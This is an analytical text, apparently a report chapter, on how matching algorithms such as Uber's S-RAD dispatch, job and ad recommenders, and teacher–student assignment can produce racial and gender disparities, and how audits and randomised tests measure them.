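Uber also uses matching to reduce sexual assaults. Its software, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), gives each possible pairing of rider and driver a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is similar to the pair scores used in call centres, except that Uber wants a low one.

*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation based largely on sealed court records, traces the development of S-RAD, Uber's software for predicting safety incidents. By 2016, Uber's data scientists had concluded that such incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation described a model with 43 predictors, including complaints about a "creepy driver", a history of safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup point. Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018, and an internal report found that it predicted 15% of sexual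 assaults on basic rides. The software was running across the United States by 2022.

That 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how many trips the software marked as risky. If it marked 15% of all trips, it did no better than chance, but if it marked 1%, it did very well.

The software weighs the risk score against waiting time. For example, one driver might be three minutes away with a risk score of 0.8, and another six minutes away with a score of 0.4. If the software treats a point of risk as equal to five minutes of waiting, the first driver's total is seven and the second's is eight, so the first driver gets the trip. If a point of risk equals ten minutes, the totals are eleven and ten, and the second driver gets it. Uber hasn't published how many minutes it uses. It also sets risk thresholds, which vary by city and time of day, above which it can block a pairing.

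Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied to the investigation the same day in *Uber's record on safety is clear*. Nilles credited S-RAD with helping to cut the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct by 10%, and described this as part of an overall fall of 44% between 2017 and 2022. Uber repeated both figures in 2026. Uber did not explain in either account how it separated the software's effect from the effects of its other safety measures or of changes in who was travelling.

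Uber has the means to measure whether S-RAD reduces reports of assault and misconduct. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuits over assaults by drivers, refers to a "holdout group" of trips on which Uber took no action based on the risk scores. These trips work like the off periods in a call centre. Steel reports 400,181 trips with reports of assault or misconduct from 2017 to 2022, and Nilles puts the total number of trips at 6.3 billion, which makes about six reports per 100,000 trips. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in reports at the usual threshold for statistical significance, Uber would need about 13 million holdout trips, assuming a much larger number of ordinary ones. At about a billion trips a year, a 1% holdout would supply them in about 16 months. The most serious reports occur on one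 trip in five million, so the same test for those would need four billion holdout trips, too many for Uber to measure whether S-RAD prevents a tenth of the gravest assaults.

Steel's main criticism is that Uber kept sending out trips its software had marked as dangerous, which a 2024 internal document acknowledged. Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reported that a passenger's lawyer, at a January 2026 trial in Phoenix, suggested that blocking the tenth of trips with the highest scores could prevent half of all reported assaults. If so, those trips would be five times as likely as average to lead to a reported assault. Even if the same ratio held for every kind of report, including misconduct, only about one in 3,100 of those trips would lead to a report. Uber argues that refusing them would strand people outside bars late at night and encourage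 them to drive drunk or walk home. That argument has less force when Uber could send a lower-risk driver from a few minutes further away instead of refusing the rider.

The passenger's trip had scored 0.81, above the late-night average for Phoenix, and Uber hadn't told her. Uber's director of applied science, Sunny Wong, testified that telling riders their scores wouldn't be practical, and that a score is a tool for comparing options, not a probability of assault. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $8.5 million in February. According to FindLaw, the jury held Uber liable because the driver had acted as its "apparent agent", someone who appears to act on a company's behalf, but rejected her claims of negligence and defective design.

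### Whether S-RAD uses anyone's sex

Wong testified that S-RAD doesn't consider the driver's sex or past complaints against the driver. Uber's published accounts neither mention the rider's sex as an input nor rule it out. Uber bars the use of race, gender and other protected characteristics in setting prices, but its report includes no such rule for matching. Uber can estimate a rider's sex, and Tech Brew reports that it does so from first names for its option to request a woman driver, which became available nationwide in March 2026.

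| Possible input | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Pickup location and time of day | Used, according to the trial report |
| How often the driver seeks trips at night and on weekends | Used; a higher rate raises the risk score |
| Driver's experience, late-night record and rider feedback | In Uber's example of how the software chooses |
| Whether the rider is new | In the same example |
| Past complaints against the driver | In the 2017 model, but not in the present score, according to Wong |
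| Driver's sex | Not used, according to Wong |
| Rider's sex | Unknown |

The evidence seems to conflict on whether late-night work counts for or against a driver. In Uber's example, a new rider who requests a late trip from a nightlife area may get an experienced driver with a strong record of late-night trips and good feedback. But Courthouse News reported that Uber's S-RAD model treats drivers who seek many night and weekend trips as riskier, because they may be looking for vulnerable passengers. Both could be true if the model combines the number of late trips with riders' ratings of those trips, but Uber hasn't said whether it does.

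The hours a driver works give some indication of the driver's sex. According to an internal Uber document quoted by Steel, fear for their safety kept some women from driving at certain hours. If men make up more of the late-night drivers, a model that raises the risk score for night work will on average give men higher scores, even without a field for sex. Riders may want this, since Steel reports that men commit the vast majority of assaults. But drivers with daytime jobs, who can work only in the evenings and on weekends, may also lose trips because their schedules resemble those of dangerous drivers. On the Asian platform that Chen and colleagues studied, late-night work could instead raise a driver's priority.

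Rider feedback can also make dispatch depend on race. If passengers give minority drivers lower ratings for the same service, software that prioritizes highly rated drivers will send minority drivers fewer late-night trips, and the company will record the difference as a safety measure.

The May 2026 court order may produce better evidence. It covers all cases filed afterwards and 200 existing ones chosen by the passengers' lawyers. For each trip, Uber must list every pairing that it scored and treated as available, with the driver's "gender or inferred gender", the risk score, and the waiting time or distance, and must state whether the trip was in the holdout group. A lawyer could then see whether a lower-risk driver, or a woman, was available, for example, two minutes further away.

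These records will cover only trips on which a passenger has alleged assault or misconduct, and the form marks them confidential. To find out whether S-RAD separates men and women, someone would have to run the call-centre audit on ordinary trips and compare how often women rode with women inside and outside the holdout group. The same comparison would show whether riders in some neighbourhoods waited longer for a driver the software rated safe, and which drivers lost trips as a result.

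## Matching people with jobs by predicted response

Employers and applicants can turn each other down, so software that recommends jobs has to predict both whether a person will click on a vacancy or apply for it and whether the employer will reply. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, treats this as the main difference between job markets and ordinary recommendation. A candidate may want a job they aren't qualified for, or an employer may want someone who will refuse the offer.

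### Multiplying two predictions

The usual method multiplies the two chances. *A Best-of-Both Approach to Improve Match Predictions and Reciprocal Recommendations* (2024) describes a service that shows each company a ranked list of job seekers. The company decides whom to contact, and a match occurs only if that person answers. Where job seekers make the first move, the same reasoning gives

P(match) = P(person applies) · P(employer replies to the application)

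Multiplying the chance that a person applies by the chance that the employer replies compounds any difference between groups. Suppose men apply for 10% of the engineering jobs they see and equally qualified women for 8%, and employers reply to 20% of the men and 15% of the women. If the model can tell the two groups' records apart, even without a field for sex, an engineering job scores 2% for a man and 1.2% for a woman. Women are a fifth less likely to apply and a quarter less likely to get a reply, but their score is 40% lower. If an office job scores 1.5% for everyone, the engineering job ranks first for the man and the office job ranks first for the woman.

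The order of the list then affects the records. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2021) multiplies the chance that a job suits a person by the chance that the person reads far enough down the list to see it. It models employers reading through applicants in the same way, and *MODE* (2026) uses a similar model. In the example, suppose people notice only half of the jobs in second place. Then 4% of the women apply for the engineering job, compared with 10% of the men. Software that ignored position would estimate that women were 60% less interested, when the real difference is 20%.

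An employer's reply is also a poor measure of whether the candidate could do the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends predicting whether a candidate meets job-related criteria separately from what the candidate prefers. When employers ignore qualified women, the system predicts fewer replies for women. A prediction of qualification wouldn't contain that prejudice unless its makers defined "qualified" by whom employers chose in the past.

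Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked with the French public employment service, France Travail, on what a recommender should maximise if it exists to help the job seeker. In their model, people apply when a job is appealing enough to justify the effort and the risk of rejection. The value of showing someone a job is

value = p · σ · ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, Δ is how far the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that makes applying worthwhile, and σ measures how much individual tastes vary. With σ = 1, a job with Δ = 1 and a 10% chance of success is worth 0.13, and 73% of the people who see it apply. A job with Δ = 0 and a 30% chance is worth 0.21, and 50% apply. A system that maximised applications would rank the first job higher, even though it is worth less.

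In the first of two randomised experiments, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. In the second, a ranking close to the formula for combining the two scored highest on the researchers' measure of benefit to job seekers, but a ranking based on predicted applications scored only slightly lower. So in France, at least, job seekers lost little when jobs were ranked by predicted behaviour.

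Employers' prejudice enters this formula through p. If employers hire qualified women half as often for some job, p is halved for women. Δ falls too, because a job they are less likely to get has to be more appealing to be worth the effort of applying. A system designed purely for women's benefit would move that job down their lists. This would save them some wasted applications, but it would also hide vacancies at the employers who would have hired them.

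### LinkedIn's account of its matching

LinkedIn employees have described parts of its matching in a series of papers. Its search tool for recruiters has to find people who fit the query and will also show interest when the recruiter writes to them, according to *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018). The review *Job Recommender Systems* (2021) describes how LinkedIn's job recommender used features of the person and the job, combinations of those features, and a measure of how similar their texts were.

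By 2024 LinkedIn was also learning from confirmed hires, meaning members who moved to a new company after applying through a LinkedIn job. *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (2024) describes software that compares these members' profiles with their new jobs to learn which attributes go together. A quality control microbiologist, for example, might be a strong match for a job as a drug safety associate on that basis alone. Hires are better evidence than clicks of who gets the work, but they also reflect employers' past preferences. If employers in some trade have hired mostly men, the software will mostly learn to link its jobs to job titles that men hold.

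LinkedIn's newest search system uses a small language model to rank results by both relevance and likely engagement. The share of poor matches among the first ten job search results fell by 47%, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026). Results could still differ between men and women in ways that this average doesn't show.

The company's corrections deal mainly with exposure, which depends on who or what appears near the top of a list. In one correction, the recommender adjusts its ranking for the number of applications each job is likely to get, which spreads job seekers over more employers.

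When a recruiter searches for candidates, LinkedIn re-orders the results to reach a chosen share of each gender. If the chosen share of women is 40%, about four of the first ten results should be women. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports that this re-ordering nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results and didn't harm LinkedIn's business metrics. The paper leaves open how a company should choose the share.

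Even when software ranks candidates fairly, a recruiter can skip the women on its list. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), by researchers then at LinkedIn, therefore measures the software's bias separately from its users' bias. The paper's standard is equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, and it applies this standard to gender in two of LinkedIn's recommendation systems.

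LinkedIn has also checked whether added exposure is useful to the people who get it. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) describes a test on "People Also Viewed", a panel that suggests other members' profiles. The test compared how often the old and new models led to good connections with women, meaning that the woman accepted an invitation, replied to a message and didn't report the sender.

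### How an ad auction weighs predicted engagement

People who use a job recommender are usually looking for work. A job advert on Facebook also reaches people who aren't, and Facebook decides which of them see it.

The advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as getting clicks. Whenever someone in that audience is about to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers trying to reach them. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the bid, the estimated rate at which people act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance to that person. An ad that people are likely to click can therefore beat one with a higher bid.

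Suppose, as an invented example, that a timber company bids $1 per click for a job advert, and the platform multiplies the bid by the chance of a click. If men click 1.2% of the time and women 0.8%, the ad is worth 1.2 cents when shown to a man and 0.8 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.6 to 1.4 cents, the timber ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, its audience is 75% male and 82% of its clicks come from men, compared with 60% if it were shown equally to both. If the best rival were always worth exactly one cent, no woman would see the ad.

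An ad can reach fewer of the people who are more likely to click on it. In an earlier field test that Ali and colleagues cite, Lambrecht found that ads promoting science and technology reached more men than women, although women clicked on them more often. Lambrecht attributed this to competition from other advertisers, which makes women more expensive to reach. Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. A small employer could therefore reach mostly men because its ad budget is small.

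### Job adverts with identical settings

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, from doctor to lumberjack, to the same audience at the same time, with the same budget. Each advert linked to real vacancies and ran with five different pictures.

Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. They could then infer a viewer's likely race from the location Facebook reported. About a tenth of the ads went to people outside those areas, whom the researchers couldn't classify.

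In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. All the ads faced the same competition for the same users, so competition from other advertisers can't explain the differences. Ali and colleagues caution that their results apply to their own ads, and that other lumberjack ads might reach a different audience.

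To test whether viewers' reactions caused this kind of skew, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares. When the target was all adult users in the United States, the invisible photographs of stereotypically masculine subjects went to an audience about 60% male, and the feminine ones to an audience about 45% male, much like the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would respond.

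The lumber result could still reflect a difference in qualifications rather than discrimination, because more men than women have worked in forestry. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addresses this by running adverts in pairs, for two jobs that need similar qualifications at companies with different shares of women on their staff. For example, anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart, so if the Domino's advert reaches more men than the Instacart one, qualifications can't be the reason.

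| Pair of adverts | Women already in such jobs | Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drivers, Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | Significant gap in all three runs | No significant gap |
| Software engineers, Nvidia and Netflix | 14% to 19%, and 35% | Significant gap in all three runs | No significant gap |
| Sales staff, a car dealer and a jeweller | 17.9% and 62% (industry figures) | Significant gap in all three runs | One borderline gap in three runs, in the unexpected direction |

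On Facebook, women were always more likely to see the advert from the employer or industry that already had more women. Imana and colleagues had set these adverts to reach people likely to act on them. When they instead set them to reach as many people as possible, the gender gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in at least two of three runs for each pair. An employer's choice of objective can therefore widen the gaps.

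The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. LinkedIn gave advertisers no breakdown by gender, so the researchers inferred viewers' gender from their counties. They couldn't classify 31% to 44% of the views in the runs they describe in detail. In one run, women made up 49% of the classified views for the Domino's advert and 54% for the Instacart advert. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. A single run had too few views to reliably detect gaps smaller than about nine points, so the test may have missed a smaller skew on LinkedIn.

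### Skew that people's own choices explain

Paired adverts rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in preferences. Women may be more interested in Instacart because they know other women who work there, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. When the campaign group Global Witness complained to British regulators, a Facebook spokesperson said the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in".

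Judging this defence requires counting both who saw an advert and who applied after seeing it. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are qualified for a job. The platform shows the advert to 6,000 of the men and 3,000 of the women, and 5% of those men and 4% of those women apply. The applicants are then 300 men and 120 women, so 29% are women. If the platform had shown the advert to 4,500 of each, the same application rates would have produced 225 men and 180 women, or 44% women. People's own choices explain the fall from 50% to 44%, and the platform's unequal delivery explains the fall from 44% to 29%.

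The calculation assumes that the 3,000 women who saw the advert are typical, but they probably aren't. The platform picked the women it predicted were most likely to respond, and the women it left out might have applied less often. The same is true of the men. To find the real rates, the platform would have to show some adverts to randomly chosen members of the audience, much as a call centre can pair a few callers at random. An outside researcher can't do this, because the platform controls delivery even when the advertiser asks only for reach.

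### Meta's corrections

To settle several lawsuits, Meta, which owns Facebook, first stopped advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues warned that this wouldn't address discrimination in delivery and might make it matter more, because advertisers would choose larger audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over the delivery of housing adverts, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which narrows the gap in make-up between the audience eligible to see an advert and the people who see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts and found that it narrowed this gap but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached.

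The settlement's terms allowed this. They are based on impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than the number of people who see it. If Meta shows an ad once each to 1,000 men and ten times each to 100 women, the impressions are equal, but ten times as many men have seen it. The terms also let Meta close a gap by showing the ad to fewer men without reaching any more women, and apply the correction only to small advertisers. The evaluation tested another method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the settlement didn't make the higher prices unavoidable.

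### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took this evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

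On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts to Dutch users. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, sets out the reasoning. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove but did not. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any it finds.

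MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged its algorithm can use gender data but didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes. In its defence, Meta has said publicly that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This doesn't address the institute's finding, which concerned the choices Meta's own software makes after the advertiser has finished.

France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar decision on 10 October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from adverts that campaign groups had placed. One for a childcare job went to an audience that was 94% women, and one for a pilot went to an audience that was 85% men. The ombudsman presumed indirect discrimination from these figures. Both men and women were missing job adverts, but women stood to lose more if the jobs they didn't see paid better.

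These tests compared different occupations, so unlike Imana and colleagues' pairs, they couldn't rule out differences in qualifications as a cause of the gap. Most trained pilots are men, which may explain some of the 85%. Under the European rules, this uncertainty counted against Meta, because only Meta has the data to show how much of the gap qualifications explain.

The ombudsman gave Meta three months to report what it would do to keep job adverts free of discrimination. Meta rejected the decision in November 2025 and said it was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. The ombudsman's decisions aren't binding. When a company ignores a recommendation, the ombudsman can order it to act by a set date and then publish a report naming the company. The annual report of April 2026 records neither a reply from Meta nor such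 an order, and refers to the company only as an online platform.

### Shortlists and recruiters

Skew can begin with who sees a job, and software or recruiters can add to it after people apply. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A regulator who checked only overall hiring rates would have passed the system.

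The results by sector were less reassuring. Women already made up 70.7% of matched candidates in healthcare, and shortlisting raised their share by 4.9 percentage points. Men and women also ended up with significantly different salaries in 12 of 20 sectors, with the largest gap, €2,012, in internet and technology, so the concentration of women in certain sectors can't fully explain the pay gap. Men and women were shortlisted at similar rates for low-paid jobs, and the difference in shortlisting rates was concentrated in better-paid ones.

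Recruiters can also favor the gender that is less common among candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined which candidates recruiters contacted when they worked with a recommender. In childcare, 63.7% of the CVs were women's, but men were over-represented among the people contacted. The same happened in nursing, psychology and two other fields with mostly female candidates. The study suggests that recruiters may notice the imbalance and overcompensate. An auditor who measured only the software's ranking, even perfectly, would therefore misjudge who hears from employers.

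### Language models that read résumés

Older matching systems compared keywords. Newer ones turn each résumé and each vacancy into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank pairs by how similar the lists are. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) used a simple version on 904,576 résumés and 12 million vacancies. A model trained on the vacancy texts gave each word 300 numbers, and each document's embedding was the average over its words.

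Removing names doesn't remove gender from such numbers, since men and women may describe the same work in different words. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) argues that the problem starts before ranking. If a model has learned to associate certain job titles with men, it places qualified women further from those jobs, and every later step uses these distorted distances. A correction such as LinkedIn's re-ordering can move women up a list, but it can't help women the first search missed.

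Chatbots can also suggest jobs directly. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 fictitious profiles of men and women with similar experience and asked it to suggest a job title, an industry and three adjectives for each person. Because the profiles were invented, the job seekers' own choices couldn't have caused any difference. The suggested jobs and industries didn't differ significantly by gender. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as these 27% of the time for jobs and 38% for industries. The adjectives did differ significantly, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time.

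A platform that used only the suggested job might therefore treat the men and women in this test alike. But if it saved the adjectives as a summary for recruiters, or fed them into the model that predicts employers' replies, the difference in wording could affect who gets an interview.

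## Pairing students with tutors and teachers

Schools and tutoring companies want to pair students with people who will help them learn, but the learning can take years to show. In some studies, a teacher's race or sex predicts how much students learn, so software that predicts learning accurately could end up pairing people by race or sex. The best evidence comes from experiments that assigned students to teachers at random. Ordinary school records have the same weakness as the hospital records in the newborn study, because one group of teachers may have had students with better prospects from the start.

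### Same-race teachers and later schooling

In 1986 Tennessee began Project STAR, an experiment on class size. Participating schools randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small or regular classes from kindergarten to third grade, so chance also decided which pupils had a Black teacher. Gershenson, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers*, followed 11,245 of these pupils, 4,064 of them Black, through college records until they were about 30. They compared Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher in those grades with Black pupils in the same school and cohort who had none. Those with a Black teacher were six percentage points more likely to enrol in college, a rise of 19%, and nine points more likely to finish high school, a rise of 13%.

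The college result is stronger than the graduation result, because graduation records exist for only 44% of the pupils and having had a Black teacher affected whether a pupil's record was missing. Almost all the extra college enrolment was in two-year colleges, and the researchers couldn't tell whether more pupils finished a degree. Disadvantaged boys accounted for most of the gain. In North Carolina, where the researchers had more pupils but no random assignment, Black pupils also benefited from Black teachers, and they gained more when the teacher was the same sex as they were.

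A pairing system trained on the same year's test scores would have missed much of this. The early gains in Tennessee looked larger for Black girls, though the estimates were imprecise. The lasting gains were larger for Black boys. White pupils scored lower in the years when they had a Black teacher but showed no significant harm later. Software that maximised same-year scores would therefore keep Black teachers away from white pupils to prevent a loss that seems to have been temporary.

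The effect of having a teacher of the same race also varies by subject. *The Impact of Same Race Teachers* (Kurylo, 2022) used data from another project that assigned teachers to classes at random. Black pupils with a Black teacher did better in mathematics, but the effect in English was small and could have been due to chance.

### Tutors of the same sex or race

The tutoring trial by Bleiberg and colleagues took place in five New England high schools in 2021–22, with 23 tutors, nine of them women. Girls with women tutors scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than girls with male tutors on three survey questions about their interest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They were also more likely to average at least a C-minus in mathematics (55.6% compared with 51.8%). There was no significant difference in attendance or in scores on the tutoring company's own mathematics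 test, and boys with male tutors didn't become more interested.

The effect on interest is probably smaller than 0.73 standard deviations. Only 204 of the 422 students answered the survey, which leaves about 50 girls with each kind of tutor. Groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, so an estimate that reaches statistical significance is likely to be too high. The difference in grades amounts to about four girls. There were nine women tutors, so one or two outstanding ones could also account for much of the result.

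The trial provides weaker evidence about online tutoring. The company had planned to send tutors to every school but couldn't hire enough local people, so three of the five schools got online tutoring. The effect on girls' interest was 0.62 standard deviations in person and 0.31 online, and the online figure wasn't statistically significant. The two groups of schools may have differed in other ways. Both figures are below the overall estimate of 0.73, which would normally fall between them, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the researchers fitted their model.

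Bartoš, Glogowsky and Rincke (2025) studied race in online lessons by editing videos to change a tutor's apparent race, so that other differences between tutors couldn't explain the results. American conservatives were more likely to ignore advice from tutors who appeared to be Black, and they performed worse than learners with white tutors. But they didn't avoid Black tutors when choosing one, and the bias disappeared when more was at stake. Liberals favoured Black tutors and learned equally well from both.

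These conservatives' bias would not show up in a platform's data if it recorded only which tutors learners chose. If it recorded how much they learned, their bias would lower Black tutors' scores, much as customers' prejudice lowered women's sales at the travel agency, and the software would match these learners with white tutors.

### Reassigning teachers by what they do best

Schools could also ignore teachers' race and match pupils to teachers using each teacher's record with different kinds of pupil. Delgado (2023), in *Disparate Teacher Effects, Comparative Advantage, and Match Quality*, used 1.8 million test scores from Chicago's public schools to estimate each teacher's effect on Black and non-Black pupils separately. A teacher has a comparative advantage with Black pupils if their effect on Black pupils minus their effect on non-Black pupils is larger than it is for the average teacher.

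Such estimates can be spurious. Delgado cites a 2021 study by Bitler and colleagues in which teachers' apparent effects on their pupils' height were nearly as large as their effects on mathematics and reading. Delgado checked the Chicago estimates by looking at what happened when one teacher replaced another. Black pupils' scores changed by almost exactly the predicted amount, and other pupils' scores didn't change.

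Delgado then simulated new assignments. The highest average score came from sending the teachers with the largest advantage with Black pupils to the classrooms with the most Black pupils. The gain was 16% of what Delgado estimates a district would get from replacing its weakest 5% of teachers with average ones, and the gap between Black and white pupils widened by 4%. Sending the strongest teachers overall to those classrooms narrowed the gap by 16% but lowered the average. A compromise narrowed the gap by 2% without lowering the average.

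These assignments sort teachers by their pupils' race, but not necessarily by the teachers' own race, since Delgado found that teachers of any race can have an advantage with Black pupils. An auditor who counted only same-race pairs could miss the sorting.

Laverde, Mykerezi and colleagues (2026), in *Match Effects and the Gains from Alternative Job Assignments*, found that race mattered less than prior scores for how well a teacher suited a pupil. They studied 823 teachers of grades four to eight in a Midwestern city. Teachers there choose where to apply, so the researchers accounted for that choice using driving time from home, which affects where teachers work but probably not how well they teach. The standard deviation of teachers' relative effectiveness, in test-score units, was 0.024 with Black or Hispanic pupils and 0.110 with pupils who were already proficient. Having a teacher of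 the same race added 0.004, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Reassigning these teachers without dismissing any or leaving any worse off could raise mathematics scores by 0.125 standard deviations.

| Source of the gain | Standard deviations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger teachers in larger classes | 0.033 | 26% |
| Matching on recorded traits, including race and prior proficiency | 0.010 | 8% |
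| Fit between teacher and school that recorded traits don't explain | 0.082 | 66% |

Sorting by race or prior score produced almost none of the gain, and the researchers didn't match teachers to pupils by family income. The total gain is an upper limit because it assumes that the district knows how well each teacher would do at every school, including those where the teacher has never worked. White and high-scoring pupils gained most. When the researchers maximised the number of proficient pupils instead, white pupils and others gained about equally.

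Matching on recorded traits adds little in schools because most classes are mixed, so a teacher who is best with proficient students also has to teach the others. One-to-one tutoring doesn't have this limit. If tutors differ as much as these teachers do, software could improve results by sorting students by prior score, but this would also separate them by race wherever scores differ by race. Suppose 60 of 100 white students and 30 of 100 Black students are proficient, and the software assigns proficient students to separate tutors. Two-thirds of those tutors' students would be white, and 64% of the other tutors' students would be Black.

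### The Air Force Academy experiment

In the reassignment studies, the researchers calculated what new assignments would achieve but didn't try them. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) tested a new assignment at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy divides its first-year students into squadrons of about 30, who live in adjacent rooms and eat and study together. All the students take the same required courses and exams, so their grades are easy to compare.

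The academy had long assigned students to squadrons at random, apart from spreading women, ethnic minorities and athletes evenly. By chance, some squadrons had more students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the college entrance test. Carrell and colleagues used data from the classes of 2005 to 2010 to estimate how these classmates affected the third of students with the lowest predicted grades. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of classmates with high verbal scores raised these students' average by about 0.046 grade points. The typical student's average was 2.8.

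About a fifth of the academy's students were on academic probation, and its leaders wanted to reduce that number. For the classes of 2011 and 2012, the researchers randomly chose half of the new students and used an algorithm to place them in squadrons. The algorithm gave weak students as many classmates with high verbal scores as possible while keeping the squadrons equal in size and balanced by sex, ethnicity and athletic recruitment. This left students of middling ability mostly in squadrons of their own. The other half of the new students were assigned to squadrons at random, as before.

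| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted change in grades | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weakest students did worse by slightly more than the researchers had expected them to improve. Chance alone would produce a loss of that size only about one time in eighteen. If the prediction had been right, a result this far below it would have occurred only about 1% of the time. Classmates with high verbal scores still had an effect in the randomly assigned squadrons of the same years.

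Carrell and colleagues later asked the students to name their study partners and friends. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. The mix of people available explained 12.5 points of this, and the students' own choices explained the rest. If weak students in the designed squadrons had picked friends at random within their squadrons, their share of friends with high verbal scores would have been 11.2 points higher than in the random squadrons, but it was only 0.4 points higher. Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and they answered from memory, but partial records of who chose to room together also suggested that weak students had avoided stronger ones.

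Middling students may have gained because they no longer studied with the weakest ones. The researchers couldn't rule out a second explanation, that weak students need middling peers to benefit from strong ones.

The old data contained no warning signs. Squadrons had occasionally ended up, by chance, with many weak students, many strong ones and few in between. Under four of five definitions of such a squadron, its weak students had done slightly better than others.

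Randomly formed groups can show how a few more strong classmates affect a student when the rest of the group is ordinary. The algorithm changed the rest of the group too, and the students then chose different company. Random pairing solves the confounding problem, but predictions based on it are reliable only for arrangements much like those in the data. Students have less room to choose their company in a tutoring pair, because nobody else is in the session, but they can still skip sessions or ignore the tutor.

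The academy learned of its mistake because it had assigned half of its students to squadrons at random and could compare them with the rest. Call centres can make the same comparison by switching their pairing software on and off.

### How tutoring platforms match

Some tutoring software pairs people without predicting results. *TeachNow* (2024) describes a tool for volunteers in a very large online programming course. When a volunteer has 20 free minutes, the software looks for a student who has been online in the past minute, is working on the homework and hasn't had an offer in the past 24 hours. It offers help to one student at a time. Because the software doesn't score pairs, it can't learn anyone's prejudice, but it can still sort people by when they are free, so volunteers may mostly meet students who live in nearby time zones.

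Other systems narrow the choice and let students decide. In *SOS TUTORIA UC* (2023), an application for university students, the software notifies five possible tutors, and the student chooses among those who reply. Tutors must be competent in the subject, and the software can also look for similar or different personalities. It may include a tutor who lives further away so that the list has a mix of genders.

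TAL Education, a Chinese company, developed a system that learns to score each available teacher for each student. *An Educational System for Personalized Teacher Recommendation in K-12 Online Classrooms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that over five months the system cut the number of attempts needed to match a student with a teacher from 7.22 to 3.09. The system gives new teachers extra chances and varies its recommendations so that students are less likely to compete for the same teacher. Fewer attempts save families time, but they don't show that students learned more. If families reject teachers because of their accents, a system designed to reduce attempts will learn to recommend those teachers less.

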